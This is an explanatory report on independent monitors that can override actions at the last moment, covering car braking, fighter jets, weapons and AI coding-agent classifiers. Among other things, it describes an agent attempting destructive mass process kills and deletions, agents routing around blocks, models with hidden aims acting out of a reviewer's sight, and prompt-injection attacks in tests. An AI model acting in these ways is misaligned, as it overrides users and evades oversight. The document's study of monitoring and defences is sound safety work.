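# Independent AI monitors that can override an action at the last moment

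## What a last-moment monitor is and how to judge one

A last-moment monitor is a separate system that checks an action that a person, a controller or an AI has chosen, and can stop or change it just before it takes effect. Engineers have built such monitors into cars and fighter aircraft. Software companies now attach them to AI agents, and some writers on military ethics want them in weapons.

The most familiar example is automatic emergency braking. Sensors monitor the road ahead, and when a crash is imminent the system brakes if the driver has not, or brakes harder if the driver is braking too gently. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, defines it this way in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the rule that requires it on new cars.

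A coding agent is a language model that does programming work by running commands on a computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session in which the company's own agent, Claude Code, tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a computing cluster). The agent had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. A classifier, a second model that decides whether to allow or block each proposed command, flagged the commands before they ran.

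The weapon case is only a proposal. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, argue that a missile's seeker could recognise a Red Cross symbol in the target area and abort a strike that humans have ordered.

All three have the same parts. The *primary system* (the driver, the coding agent or the people who ordered the strike) chooses the action. The *monitor* judges that action and can *override* it, meaning stop, delay or replace it. The *fallback* is what happens instead. The car brakes, the agent looks for another way or asks its user, and the weapon follows a failsafe instruction.

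An override also has a deadline, the *last safe moment*, after which it can no longer prevent the harm. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. This example comes from *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on *runtime assurance*, the engineering practice of guarding an unverified controller with a monitor and a trusted fallback. For software, the deadline depends on what people can undo. If a command deletes the only copy of a database, the last safe moment is just before the command runs. An edit to a file under version control may stay reversible for weeks, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this as a reason for allowing edits inside a project without consulting the classifier.

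### Warnings, audits and approval prompts

A warning relies on the primary system to act. Forward collision warning alone, for example, does not brake the car. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the cockpit sounded two automatic warnings and the instructor radioed three times for the student to recover, but the unconscious pilot could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a monitor that could control the aircraft, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

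An audit comes after the last safe moment by design. Computer scientists make the same distinction between runtime verification, which detects that a program has broken a rule, and runtime enforcement, which changes what the program does so that it follows the rule. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) is about enforcement. Audits are still useful to people who build monitors. Anthropic keeps a log of its agents' misbehaviour, such as deleting remote code branches after misreading an instruction, and has adapted cases from it to describe what the classifier should block.

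A human approval prompt can stop an action, but a person has to judge each action. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, which it takes as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, which is stronger evidence, though users can reject a plan for many reasons besides danger. The work also has to wait for an answer, so a prompt wouldn't work for a car a second away from a collision. For coding agents, which can wait, the prompt is the main alternative to an automatic monitor and often its fallback.

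### Veto, delay, replacement and handover

The simplest override is a veto, which stops the action from happening. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing safety rules for AI agents. It includes a rule that stops a robot from pouring water onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet, so the robot can water a houseplant but cannot pour a mug of water over a laptop.

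A veto suffices only where doing nothing is safe. An aircraft in a dive has to be pulled up, so its monitor must supply an action of its own. Sarwar and colleagues give a cruise-control example in which the monitor delays, inserts and suppresses commands. The car starts 95 metres behind another vehicle, travelling at 10 metres per second against the other's 13.9, and must stay more than 10 metres back. Its faulty controller repeatedly issues commands to accelerate. The monitor allows acceleration only when the gap exceeds 100 metres, so it delays the first command from 1 second to 1.29 seconds, when the gap has grown enough. At 5.22 seconds the gap falls below 100 metres again while the controller is issuing no command, and the monitor inserts one to hold a steady speed. It suppresses a new command to accelerate at 9 seconds and inserts a command to slow down at 10.67 seconds. Without the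 monitor, the controller's commands would bring the car within 10 metres of the vehicle ahead.

Some monitors have only some of these abilities. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) sorts a program's actions by whether a monitor can both block and insert them, only block them, only insert them, or only observe them. If a monitor can only observe an action, it can at most raise an alarm. A monitor may be unable to insert an action because, for instance, it lacks a secret key that the action requires.

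The remaining form is handover to a person. In *AgentSpec*'s example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. Because the agent might find a different Bob, a rule makes it ask for confirmation whenever the recipient is not a verified family member. Claude Code hands over after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in one session. If nobody is there to ask, the process ends. Handover is a sound fallback only if the person has time to understand the situation, and an agent's user usually has more time than a pilot near the ground.

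A monitor can also return the decision to the primary system with a reason for the refusal. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes this arrangement in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where a separate reviewing agent approves or denies certain actions. In an illustrative snapshot of its use inside OpenAI, the reviewer denied seven actions. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. This arrangement interrupts the user less often, but the system that just erred makes the next attempt, and the monitor has to judge that attempt too.

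### Counting the errors

A monitor can fail by letting a dangerous action through (a *miss*, or false negative) or by overriding a safe one (a *false intervention*, or false positive). The table uses 1,000 hypothetical actions as an example.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never reach the monitor | 5 | 580 | 585 |
| Reach it, and it allows them | 3 (misses) | 392 | 395 |
| Reach it, and it overrides them | 12 | 8 (false interventions) | 20 |
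| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all actions that are dangerous before the monitor acts, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. *Coverage* is the share of dangerous actions that reach the monitor, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The monitor misses 3 of those 15, so its *miss rate* is 20%. It overrides 8 of the 400 safe actions that reach it, so its *false-intervention rate* is 2%.

A developer who reported only the 20% would mislead people, because 8 of the 20 dangerous actions go ahead, three that the monitor misses and five that bypass it. The base rate matters just as much to the people affected by the overrides. If only 2 in 1,000 actions were dangerous, the same monitor would stop about seven safe actions for every dangerous one.

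Low coverage is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens when an action bypasses the monitor. In the Codex snapshot, 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran inside a sandbox, a restricted environment, and never reached the reviewer. Coverage counts only dangerous actions, which the sandbox is meant to keep out, so these figures do not mean that coverage was 7%. Still, Trębacz and colleagues caution that a model with hidden aims could act within the sandbox without its actions reaching the reviewer. Users can also create gaps in coverage. Many Claude Code users had given standing permission for any command that starts a Python program, and such a command can do almost anything. Auto mode suspends these broad permissions because otherwise the most damaging commands would never reach the classifier.

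The table also depends on someone knowing which actions are dangerous. Wang and colleagues ran an agent on a public collection of risky programming tasks. In the category for unsafe handling of stored data, their rules flagged all 24 programs the agent tried to run, but the team inspected the programs and judged them all harmless. The flags count as successes or false interventions depending on whose label one accepts. Even a correct override prevents harm only if it comes before the last safe moment and the fallback works.

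A monitor's miss rate also depends on which hazards are tested. Suppose engineers stage a hundred hazards for a braking system on a clear day and it misses five. In service, it might miss far more of the hazards that drivers also fail to notice, because these cluster in fog and darkness. The relevant measure for the whole system is the *conditional miss rate*, which is how often the monitor misses when the primary system (here, the driver) has erred. When one cause makes both fail, engineers call it a *common-mode failure*. On the road, darkness is an obvious possible cause. According to NHTSA, 77% of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark, and its rule requires braking systems to avoid pedestrians in dark test conditions.

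### What "independent" can mean

The usual protection against common-mode failure is to make the monitor independent of the primary system. Independence can involve several kinds of separation, each of which helps against a different cause of failure. A monitor with its own hardware keeps running when the primary system's computer crashes, and one with its own sensors can still detect obstacles when the primary system's camera is dirty. Using different training data makes two models less likely to learn the same mistake, and a different model may not share the other's weaknesses even if both are trained on the same data. Restricting the information a monitor receives can keep out a deception that has fooled the primary system. A monitor from another developer is less likely to reflect the first team's misunderstanding of the task.

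Claude Code's classifier has some of these and lacks others. It is a separate call to a model, and it receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes the files and web pages the agent has read because they may contain planted instructions. So a web page that hijacks the agent does not directly reach the classifier. But Anthropic trained both models, and both could easily share a blind spot that comes from its training methods. Restricting the input can also remove evidence the classifier needs. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" without naming it, nothing in the classifier's input shows whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

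Auto GCAS is nearly the reverse case. A human pilot and a flight computer make decisions in almost entirely different ways, but the system depends on the aircraft's own navigation equipment. Hobbs and colleagues note that a navigation failure could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The system therefore must not activate when a subsystem it relies on has failed. This prevents a harmful override but leaves the pilot unprotected until the fault clears.

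In the weapon that Galliott and Scholz propose, the target data come from outside the weapon and the seeker senses the scene directly, so the monitor has its own source of information. But it still depends partly on the targeting process, because the weapon would abort only for an unexpected protected object, and the targeting process determines which objects are expected. A targeting mistake could therefore carry over into the monitor.

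### Compared with what

Much of the evidence on last-moment monitors comes from devices without modern AI, in which the primary system is a human, because these have been in service longest. Research on automatic braking began in the 1990s, and about 90% of new light vehicles made for the US market in 2022 had some form of it. Auto GCAS has flown on F-16s since 2014. Auto-review reached Codex users only in April 2026, and auto mode became the default on several Claude Code plans that August. The older records are relevant because runtime assurance treats the primary system as a black box, whether it is a pilot or a neural network. But they apply only partly to AI agents, because an agent intent on finishing its task may well try another route past a block, while a driver has no reason to work around automatic braking to hit the vehicle ahead. OpenAI stops a Codex session after repeated denials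 partly for that reason.

Whether a monitor makes a system safer depends on the alternative. In the invented table, 20 dangerous actions go ahead with no monitor and 8 with one. A human reviewer who checked all 1,000 actions and caught half the dangerous ones would let 10 through. A primary system that chose only 5 dangerous actions would be safer than either, with no false interventions. Anthropic calls its own classifier a substantial improvement for people who had switched all checks off and arguably a step back for those who review every command with care. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would do or where engineers can verify the primary system exhaustively, since the extra layer adds cost, complexity and new parts that can fail.

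A monitor may also change how much people use the primary system. Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often under Auto-review than under manual approval, which is meant to let agents do more work unattended. If having the monitor in the table led users to run 3,000 actions instead of 1,000, 24 dangerous actions would go ahead, compared with 20 among the original 1,000 without the monitor. A fair comparison has to count total harm as well as harm per action, and compare both with the results of what people would have done otherwise: run the primary system unguarded, have a person do the monitor's job, or spend the same effort on a primary system that makes fewer errors.

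## When control theory can prove an override safe

For some machines, engineers can prove that a monitor will prevent a given kind of harm whatever the primary system does. These proofs come from control theory, the mathematics of how to steer systems such as cars and aircraft, and are the basis of runtime assurance. Hobbs and colleagues describe the monitor as a mapping that takes the machine's current state (for a car, its position and speed) and the *desired input* from the primary system (say, pressure on the accelerator), and returns the *actual input*, which the machine carries out. The actual input must keep the machine within its safety limits and otherwise stay as close as possible to the desired input.

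The proof treats the primary system as a black box, so engineers do not have to redo it when they replace that system. This makes the method attractive for AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for machines with learned components, because testing and verification before deployment cannot anticipate every situation such a machine will face.

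### The constraint set and the safe set

The *constraint set* contains every state that breaks no safety rule right now. For a car approaching a wall, these are the states in which the car has not hit the wall. The *safe set* is the part of the constraint set in which a suitable controller can keep the car forever. Control theorists call such a set *forward invariant*, meaning that a system that starts inside it and follows that controller never leaves.

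The gap between the two sets is easy to calculate for a car that can only brake. Suppose it travels at speed $v$, its brakes slow it at a rate $a$, and a delay $t$ passes before they bite. It covers $vt$ during the delay and $v^2/2a$ while braking, so braking must start no later than this distance from the wall:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with braking of 8 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car travels 4 metres during the delay and 25 while braking, so it needs 29 metres to stop. A car 20 metres from the wall at that speed has broken no rule, but it will hit the wall at 12 metres per second even if the monitor orders full braking at once. A monitor that intervenes only when the next action would break a rule therefore acts too late.

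*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) raises the same problem for rules about the order of events. By the time a monitor detects a coming violation, a physical system may be unable to avoid it. According to the paper, runtime assurance can enforce a rule such as "never hit the wall", where any violation occurs at a definite moment. But it cannot in general enforce "eventually reach the destination", because a monitor that guaranteed this would have to do the primary system's whole job.

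### Simplex: switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture pairs the primary system with a simpler controller that engineers have verified in advance, which serves as the fallback. Many times a second, the monitor goes through the following steps:

1. It reads the current state and the desired input.
2. It uses a model of the machine to compute the state that this input would lead to one step later.
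3. If that state is in the safe set, it passes the input on unchanged.
4. If not, it gives control to the fallback.

The proof is a short induction. The machine starts in the safe set. At each step it either moves to a state the monitor has checked is in the set or follows the fallback, which by construction never leaves the set. In the car example, suppose the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds and the car is 30 metres from the wall. Holding 20 metres per second for one more step would bring it to 28 metres, closer than the 29-metre limit, so the monitor brakes now.

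Engineers can write down a car's safe set as a formula, but they usually can't for an aircraft near mountains, so the monitor simulates the fallback from the predicted state and checks that the path stays within the rules and ends somewhere safe. Auto GCAS, for example, projects its own roll and pull-up against a terrain map and takes control when the projected path, with a buffer, would meet the ground. A car's fallback can end at a standstill, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest ending in a circle that it can keep flying. Longer simulations are more sensitive to noise, so a fallback that takes a long time to reach safety is harder to trust.

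### Control-barrier filters: changing the input as little as possible

A monitor that switches between full control and full braking can be rough on passengers and wear out the machinery. A control-barrier filter adjusts the desired input gradually instead. Engineers first choose a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. If we ignore the delay, a suitable choice for the car is $h = d - v^2/2a$, the distance that would remain after full braking. At each moment the filter then solves an optimisation problem:

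$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

Here $U$ is the set of inputs that the machine can physically produce, $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin $h$ changes under input $u$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The filter picks the input nearest to the desired one among those that do not shrink the margin too fast. It lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large but not at all when it is zero, which keeps the machine inside the safe set.

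For the car, $u$ is its acceleration and the margin changes at the rate $-v(1+u/a)$. If $\alpha(h)$ is $h$ per second, then at 20 metres per second the constraint becomes $u \le 8(h/20 - 1)$. At 45 metres from the wall the margin is 20 metres, and the driver may hold the current speed but not accelerate. At 35 metres the filter requires braking of at least 4 m/s², and at 25 metres it requires the full 8 m/s². Simplex with the same brakes and no delay would not intervene until about 25 metres, so the gentler filter has to start earlier. Doubling $\alpha$ would let the driver hold the speed until 35 metres, but the braking afterwards would be sharper.

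The proof also requires that at every point in the safe set some available input satisfies the constraint. If engineers design the filter for brakes that decelerate the vehicle at 8 m/s², but worn brakes manage only 6 m/s², the vehicle can reach a state where no available input satisfies the constraint. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise keeping a separate fallback for that case.

### Black-Box Simplex: a fallback that nobody has verified

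Verifying a fallback in advance is hard when the machine is complicated. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid the need for it by checking individual plans while the machine runs. At each step, the primary system proposes one command. A second controller, which may itself be a neural network that makes errors, proposes a plan that begins with that command and ends in a state where the machine should stay safe indefinitely. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the machine carries out its first command and the monitor stores the rest. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the machine carries out the next command from the last plan that passed.

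The machine always has a checked plan in reserve. The safety theorem holds no matter how badly either controller behaves, as long as the first stored plan is safe and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one. A monitor could avoid accepting unsafe plans by rejecting every new plan, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem. The primary system keeps control throughout if it always leaves a way to recover, the second controller always finds one, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

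Black-Box Simplex was tested on simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle, with neural networks for collision avoidance as the second controller. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass 175 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart against a requirement of 1,500. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept a minimum separation of 1,500.5 feet. It also interfered less. With four aircraft, both designs were safe, but the networks alone forced wide detours, with a minimum separation of 5,342 feet compared with 1,600 under Black-Box Simplex. The monitor made its forecasts with the same aircraft model that drove the simulation, so these trials did not test what happens when the model is wrong.

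### What the proofs assume

All these proofs assume a correct model of the machine, an accurate estimate of its state, a safe fallback, and enough time to switch to it.

If the monitor's model of the car is wrong, it can brake too late. On a wet road the car's brakes might manage only 4 m/s², so it would need 54 metres to stop. A monitor designed for 8 m/s² would still start braking at 29 metres, and the car would hit the wall at about 14 metres per second. Engineers can protect against this by designing for the worst road they expect, but then on dry roads the monitor brakes almost twice as far from the wall as it needs to.

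Sensor error creates the same tension. Suppose the distance reading can be wrong by 2 metres and the speed reading by 1 metre per second. If the monitor reads 20 metres per second, the true speed may be 21, at which the car needs 31.8 metres to stop, and the wall may be 2 metres nearer than measured. To be sure of stopping, the monitor must brake when it reads 33.8 metres, not 29. But if the errors are in the opposite direction, the true speed is 19 and the true distance is 35.8 metres. The car then needs only 26.4 metres, and the driver still has half a second to brake. Many drivers would have braked in that time, so for them the override was a false intervention. Changing the threshold can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, but better sensors would reduce false interventions without adding misses.

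How early an override can intervene before people object has to be measured. For Auto GCAS, test pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery would not bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground. The time allowed for sensor and model errors has to fit within those 1.5 seconds if pilots are to leave the system on.

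In Mehmood and colleagues' robot simulations, uncertainty about speed widened the range of possible positions over the course of a plan. A plan passes only if the robots stay apart at every possible position, so fewer plans pass as the ranges widen. Computing time was not the problem, since the monitor computed these ranges for seven robots in about 1.5 milliseconds.

A fallback can also be safe but keep the machine from doing its job. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) gives a robot four fallbacks to try in order: stop, back up to an earlier position, search for a new plan, and ask a person to take over. It requires developers to report both the robot's collision rate and how often it uses each fallback, since a robot that avoids collisions by constantly stopping does little work.

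In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues give a computer-checked proof of Simplex for drones with any primary system. Their monitor reads its sensors at intervals rather than continuously. In one example, a drone must keep its distance from another ahead. While working through the proof, the team found that the sampling interval needed an upper limit, equal to the time the drone takes to brake from its top speed to its minimum speed. Old data cause a similar problem. In the car, a camera image that is a tenth of a second out of date adds 2 metres to the distance at which braking must start. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, warns that slow perception can void a safety guarantee. It describes giving each batch of commands an expiry time, after which the robot must check them again before using them.

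### Learning the filter from data

Engineers cannot write equations for everything a robot's camera sees, so recent work trains parts of the monitor on data, and some of the resulting filters already run on real hardware. *ORN-CBF* (2025) trained a control-barrier filter on synthetic data and ran it 200 times a second on a small ground robot, where it performed significantly better than the baselines. In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that filters added to a finished controller are often too cautious, so they train the controller and the filter's settings together. In simulation, the method stayed within the safety limits with less computation. It still needs a valid barrier function to start from. It also builds the constraint into the controller, which leaves no separate monitor to catch the controller's errors.

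When the filter is learned, the guarantee usually becomes statistical. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies robots that plan with a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a short code and predicts how the code will change. A classifier scores each proposed action for danger. To set the threshold, engineers run the classifier on dangerous examples left out of its training and choose a value that lets through no more than, say, 1% of new dangerous actions on average. A 1% limit needs at least 99 such examples. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, but the filter then has to block more safe actions to meet it.

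However, the 1% figure holds only if the new dangers statistically resemble the test examples. A new planner that makes different mistakes could invalidate it, and engineers would then have to collect new examples. Simplex does not need this condition because its proof covers any input from the primary system.

Mootz and colleagues also calculate how many safe actions a filter must refuse. If the code discards a detail that matters for safety, the filter may be unable to tell a safe situation from a dangerous one. They group recorded actions that have similar codes and similar movements, and count the safe actions that share a group with a dangerous one. If 30 of 100 safe actions do, a filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least those 30 to stop every recorded danger.

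The researchers compared three filters for a robot navigating around obstacles. One used the world model's own encoding, another used a world model trained partly on safety labels, and the third used a separate network that read the same camera image but learned only from safety labels. At the same permitted miss rate, the separate network refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. This is evidence that separate perception helps even when both systems share a camera, although the second network cannot recover information missing from the image.

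Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained both the monitor and the fallback for language models that steer a simulated car. Their system, ReGuard, learned from eventual crashes rather than from whether the next move looked dangerous. When it drove the whole way, it reached the goal safely in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. A version with perfect knowledge of the simulation reached the goal in 85% and failed in 13%. The team also trained a monitor to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash. They paired it with a fallback that, when driving on its own, did nearly as well as the perfect-knowledge version. This pair did not substantially improve on the unguarded models, because the monitor stepped in only when it was too late to avoid a crash.

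ReGuard does not prove that its overrides are safe. It flagged only 56% of the actions from which its fallback could not recover, so it often overestimated what the fallback could recover from. Training it also requires a simulator that reliably shows the consequences of actions, and many tasks for AI agents have no such simulator.

### Tool calls

Tool calls meet two of the four assumptions fairly well. Most software can wait while a monitor checks a command, and doing nothing is often a safe fallback. But stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the data in a worse state than finishing or never starting. In Pandya and colleagues' shopping task, the agent had a limited number of steps to bring an overfull cart under budget before checkout, so an agent that refused to act would overspend.

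The harder problem is that no equation defines "dangerous". Whether deleting a folder does harm depends on what is in it, whether a copy exists and what the user meant. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that nobody can list in advance, at the design stage, all the ways an agent might fail. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) treats today's safety classifiers as rough approximations of a safe set, with no guarantee that a conversation starting inside the set stays there. According to *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), engineers can guarantee that no change an agent proposes to cloud infrastructure goes ahead without approval, but the judgement behind the approval remains probabilistic.

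Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, get a proof by reducing the agent's whole history to a few yes-or-no facts. In their file-system test, these include whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it has permission to write and whether it has received confirmation. Engineers list the possible results of each type of tool call. Logs of past sessions show how often each result occurs, and where they contain too little data, the method assumes the worst result on the list. It then computes the highest probability of harm that any agent could produce within a set number of calls, and forbids calls until that probability falls below a chosen limit.

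The resulting bound holds, at a chosen confidence level, for every agent that stays within the permitted calls. In the file-system test, the logs contained no harmful sessions, so a simpler method that took them at face value certified zero risk, even though an adversarial agent could always cause harm. Baheri and Wei's filter prevented that harm while forbidding 4.2% of the possible combinations of situation and call.

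They then ran a scripted agent and small language models behind the filter, with hidden malicious instructions in some sessions. None of the 1,050 sessions with the filter ended in harm, while the share without it ranged from none to 85%, depending on the agent. Without the filter, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, followed the malicious instructions in 31 of 39 attacked sessions. The filter blocked the deletion every time, and the model still completed as many tasks. A 3-billion-parameter model completed 39% of its tasks with the filter, up from 3% without it, because a blocked call sent it back for a confirmation it had skipped.

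The result holds only if the chosen facts capture everything about the past that affects what a call will do. Baheri and Wei's statistical test can expose a bad list of facts, as it did when they removed the one about confirmation, but it can't show that a list is complete. The proof also requires that stopping is always safe, and that the description of each call includes every detail that matters, such as which file it deletes. Describing calls this fully is feasible for six simple file operations. But for a coding agent that can run any program, the description "run a program" covers both printing a line and erasing a disk, so a filter designed for the worst case would have to block every such call.

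### Weapons in flight

A missile that does nothing will hit its target, so its fallback has to be an action, such as steering towards empty ground. The last safe moment to start depends on how sharply it can turn. Suppose a missile flies at 300 metres per second, can accelerate sideways at 50 m/s² and must land at least 200 metres from a hospital. The turn takes about 2.8 seconds, so it must begin about 850 metres away. The seeker must identify the hospital before then, and each extra second of processing adds 300 metres to the distance needed.

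Control theory suits this part of the problem well because engineers have good models of how missiles fly. But the proof also depends on where the protected people and buildings are, both at the target and wherever the weapon would land instead, and flight models don't include that information. If ground assumed to be empty holds a farmhouse, the override moves the harm to someone else. A weapon that can circle, like a fixed-wing drone, gives its operators longer to look, but only until its fuel runs out, so circling alone does not meet the proof's requirement that the fallback stay safe forever.

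Galliott and Scholz propose a weapon that would abort if its seeker recognised a Red Cross symbol. Engineers could prove that the missile can turn away in time once the seeker has recognised the symbol, but they would need trials to estimate how likely it is to do so, including through smoke or at a poor angle.

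## The probability theory of shared failures

Most monitors for AI agents, like the missile's seeker, depend on uncertain judgements. Developers often estimate how safe such a monitor makes the whole system by multiplying two error rates, and the result is usually too optimistic.

### The product rule

Suppose the primary system chooses a dangerous action once in every 1,000 actions, and tests show that the monitor misses 1 dangerous action in 100. If the two fail independently, meaning that an error by the primary system makes a miss neither more nor less likely, the chance that a dangerous action goes ahead is

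$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

Now suppose that 5% of the primary system's errors have a cause that also makes the monitor miss them. For a car this might be fog, and for a coding agent an ambiguous request that both models misread. In 10 million actions the primary system makes 10,000 dangerous errors. The monitor misses all 500 that have the shared cause, plus 1% of the other 9,500, which is 95. So 595 dangerous actions go ahead (about 6 in 100,000), compared with the 100 that the product rule predicts.

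Improving the monitor helps less than reducing the share of errors with a common cause. If developers cut the monitor's miss rate tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, it would still miss the 500 errors with a common cause and about 10 of the rest, so the total would fall from 595 to about 510, or by 14%. Halving the share of errors with a common cause, while keeping the original monitor, would cut the total to about 348, or by 42%.

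In symbols, let $p$ be the primary system's error rate, $c$ the share of its errors that also blind the monitor, and $m$ the monitor's miss rate on the rest. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) = p\,[\,c + (1-c)\,m\,]$$

The expression in brackets is the conditional miss rate, here 5.95%. It can't fall below $c$, however well the monitor does in tests. Even if $c$ were only 1%, the risk would be almost double what the product rule gives.

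Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has one sensing subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The company applies the product rule, multiplying the two subsystems' probabilities of missing a critical object to estimate the probability that both miss it. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes the same argument for any two independent sensing systems.

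The rule cuts the validation needed from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands, according to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*. If two subsystems each fail in one hour out of 10,000 and their failures are independent, they fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But if 1% of one subsystem's failures also disable the other, they fail together about once in a million hours. Testing each subsystem separately for tens of thousands of hours would produce only a handful of failures, too few to reveal a 1% overlap.

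### Primary, Guardian and Fallback

With three systems, engineers can take a majority vote. If two of three sensors indicate a need for hard braking, the car brakes. But a vote may not settle where the lane runs, because three systems can give three different answers. For such questions, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz propose Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback architecture in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*. The Primary predicts where the lane is, and the Guardian, which is the monitor in this report's terms, judges whether that prediction is valid. If it is, the car follows the Primary. Otherwise, it follows the Fallback, which makes its own lane prediction.

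Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state a theorem: if each system errs with probability at most $e$, and the errors are independent, the combination errs with a probability of order $e^2$. When all three rates equal $e$, the exact figure takes only a few lines to derive. The car ends up with a wrong lane in three cases:

- The Primary errs and the Guardian approves the error, with probability $e \cdot e = e^2$.
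- The Primary errs, the Guardian rejects the error, and the Fallback errs too, with probability $e(1-e)e$.
- The Primary is right, the Guardian rejects it anyway, and the Fallback errs, with probability $(1-e)e \cdot e$.

The sum is

$$e^2 + 2e^2(1-e) = 3e^2 - 2e^3$$

A two-out-of-three vote fails when exactly two systems err, with probability $3e^2(1-e)$, or when all three do, with probability $e^3$, which gives the same total. Mobileye uses a braking decision to explain why the totals match. If the camera and radar agree, the car follows them. If they disagree, the lidar's output must match one of them, and the car follows that pair. The car therefore always follows the majority. If each system has an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the combination fails about 3 times in a million.

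The third case is a false intervention that causes harm. False interventions can cause more failures than misses do, because a monitor may override safe actions far more often than it misses dangerous ones. Suppose the Primary errs once in 1,000 actions, and the Guardian misses 1% of those errors but also rejects 2% of the correct actions. If the Fallback errs once in 1,000 uses, misses cause 1 failure in 100,000 actions and false interventions cause about 2.

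The theorem can greatly understate the failure rate when errors aren't independent. If all three error rates stay at 1 in 1,000 but 5% of the Primary's errors also fool the Guardian, the system fails about 53 times in a million instead of 3. The Fallback can't help in those extra cases, because the Guardian never hands control to it. If the shared cause affects the Primary and the Fallback instead, the Guardian can reject the Primary's wrong lane, but the car then follows the Fallback's wrong lane, and the failure rate is about the same.

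Some cars already use similar designs. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), BMW's Personal Pilot L3 computes safety constraints from each sensor channel separately and switches to a safe fallback path if the car violates two or more of these constraints. Requiring two violations prevents one faulty sensor from triggering the switch, but it also means a hazard visible to only one sensor will not trigger it.

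*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) compares a three-way vote with three designs that use a monitor and a fallback. Raising the share of component failures with a common cause from 5% to 20% hardly changed the proportion of simulated cars that ended up safely stopped rather than in an unsafe state. It also lengthened the average time before a car stopped working, because the model held each component's total failure rate fixed, so common failures replaced separate ones.

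This result gives little reassurance about shared perception errors. In the baseline model, 70% of failed components go silent, and the rest of the car can detect the silence and stop. When two systems both overlook a pedestrian, there is no such signal. Drago and colleagues also had to assume the share of each failure type, using preliminary estimates and guidelines agreed with an industry working group.

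### Some situations are harder than others

Two systems can fail together even if no single event, such as a sensor fault, disables both. In a study for NASA, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why. They imagined a large population of programmers, each writing a program to the same specification. They measured the difficulty of each input $x$ by $\theta(x)$, the share of these programs that would fail on it.

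Now pick two programs at random. On input $x$ they both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$, because the programmers worked separately. Averaged over all the inputs that occur in use, the probability that both fail is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

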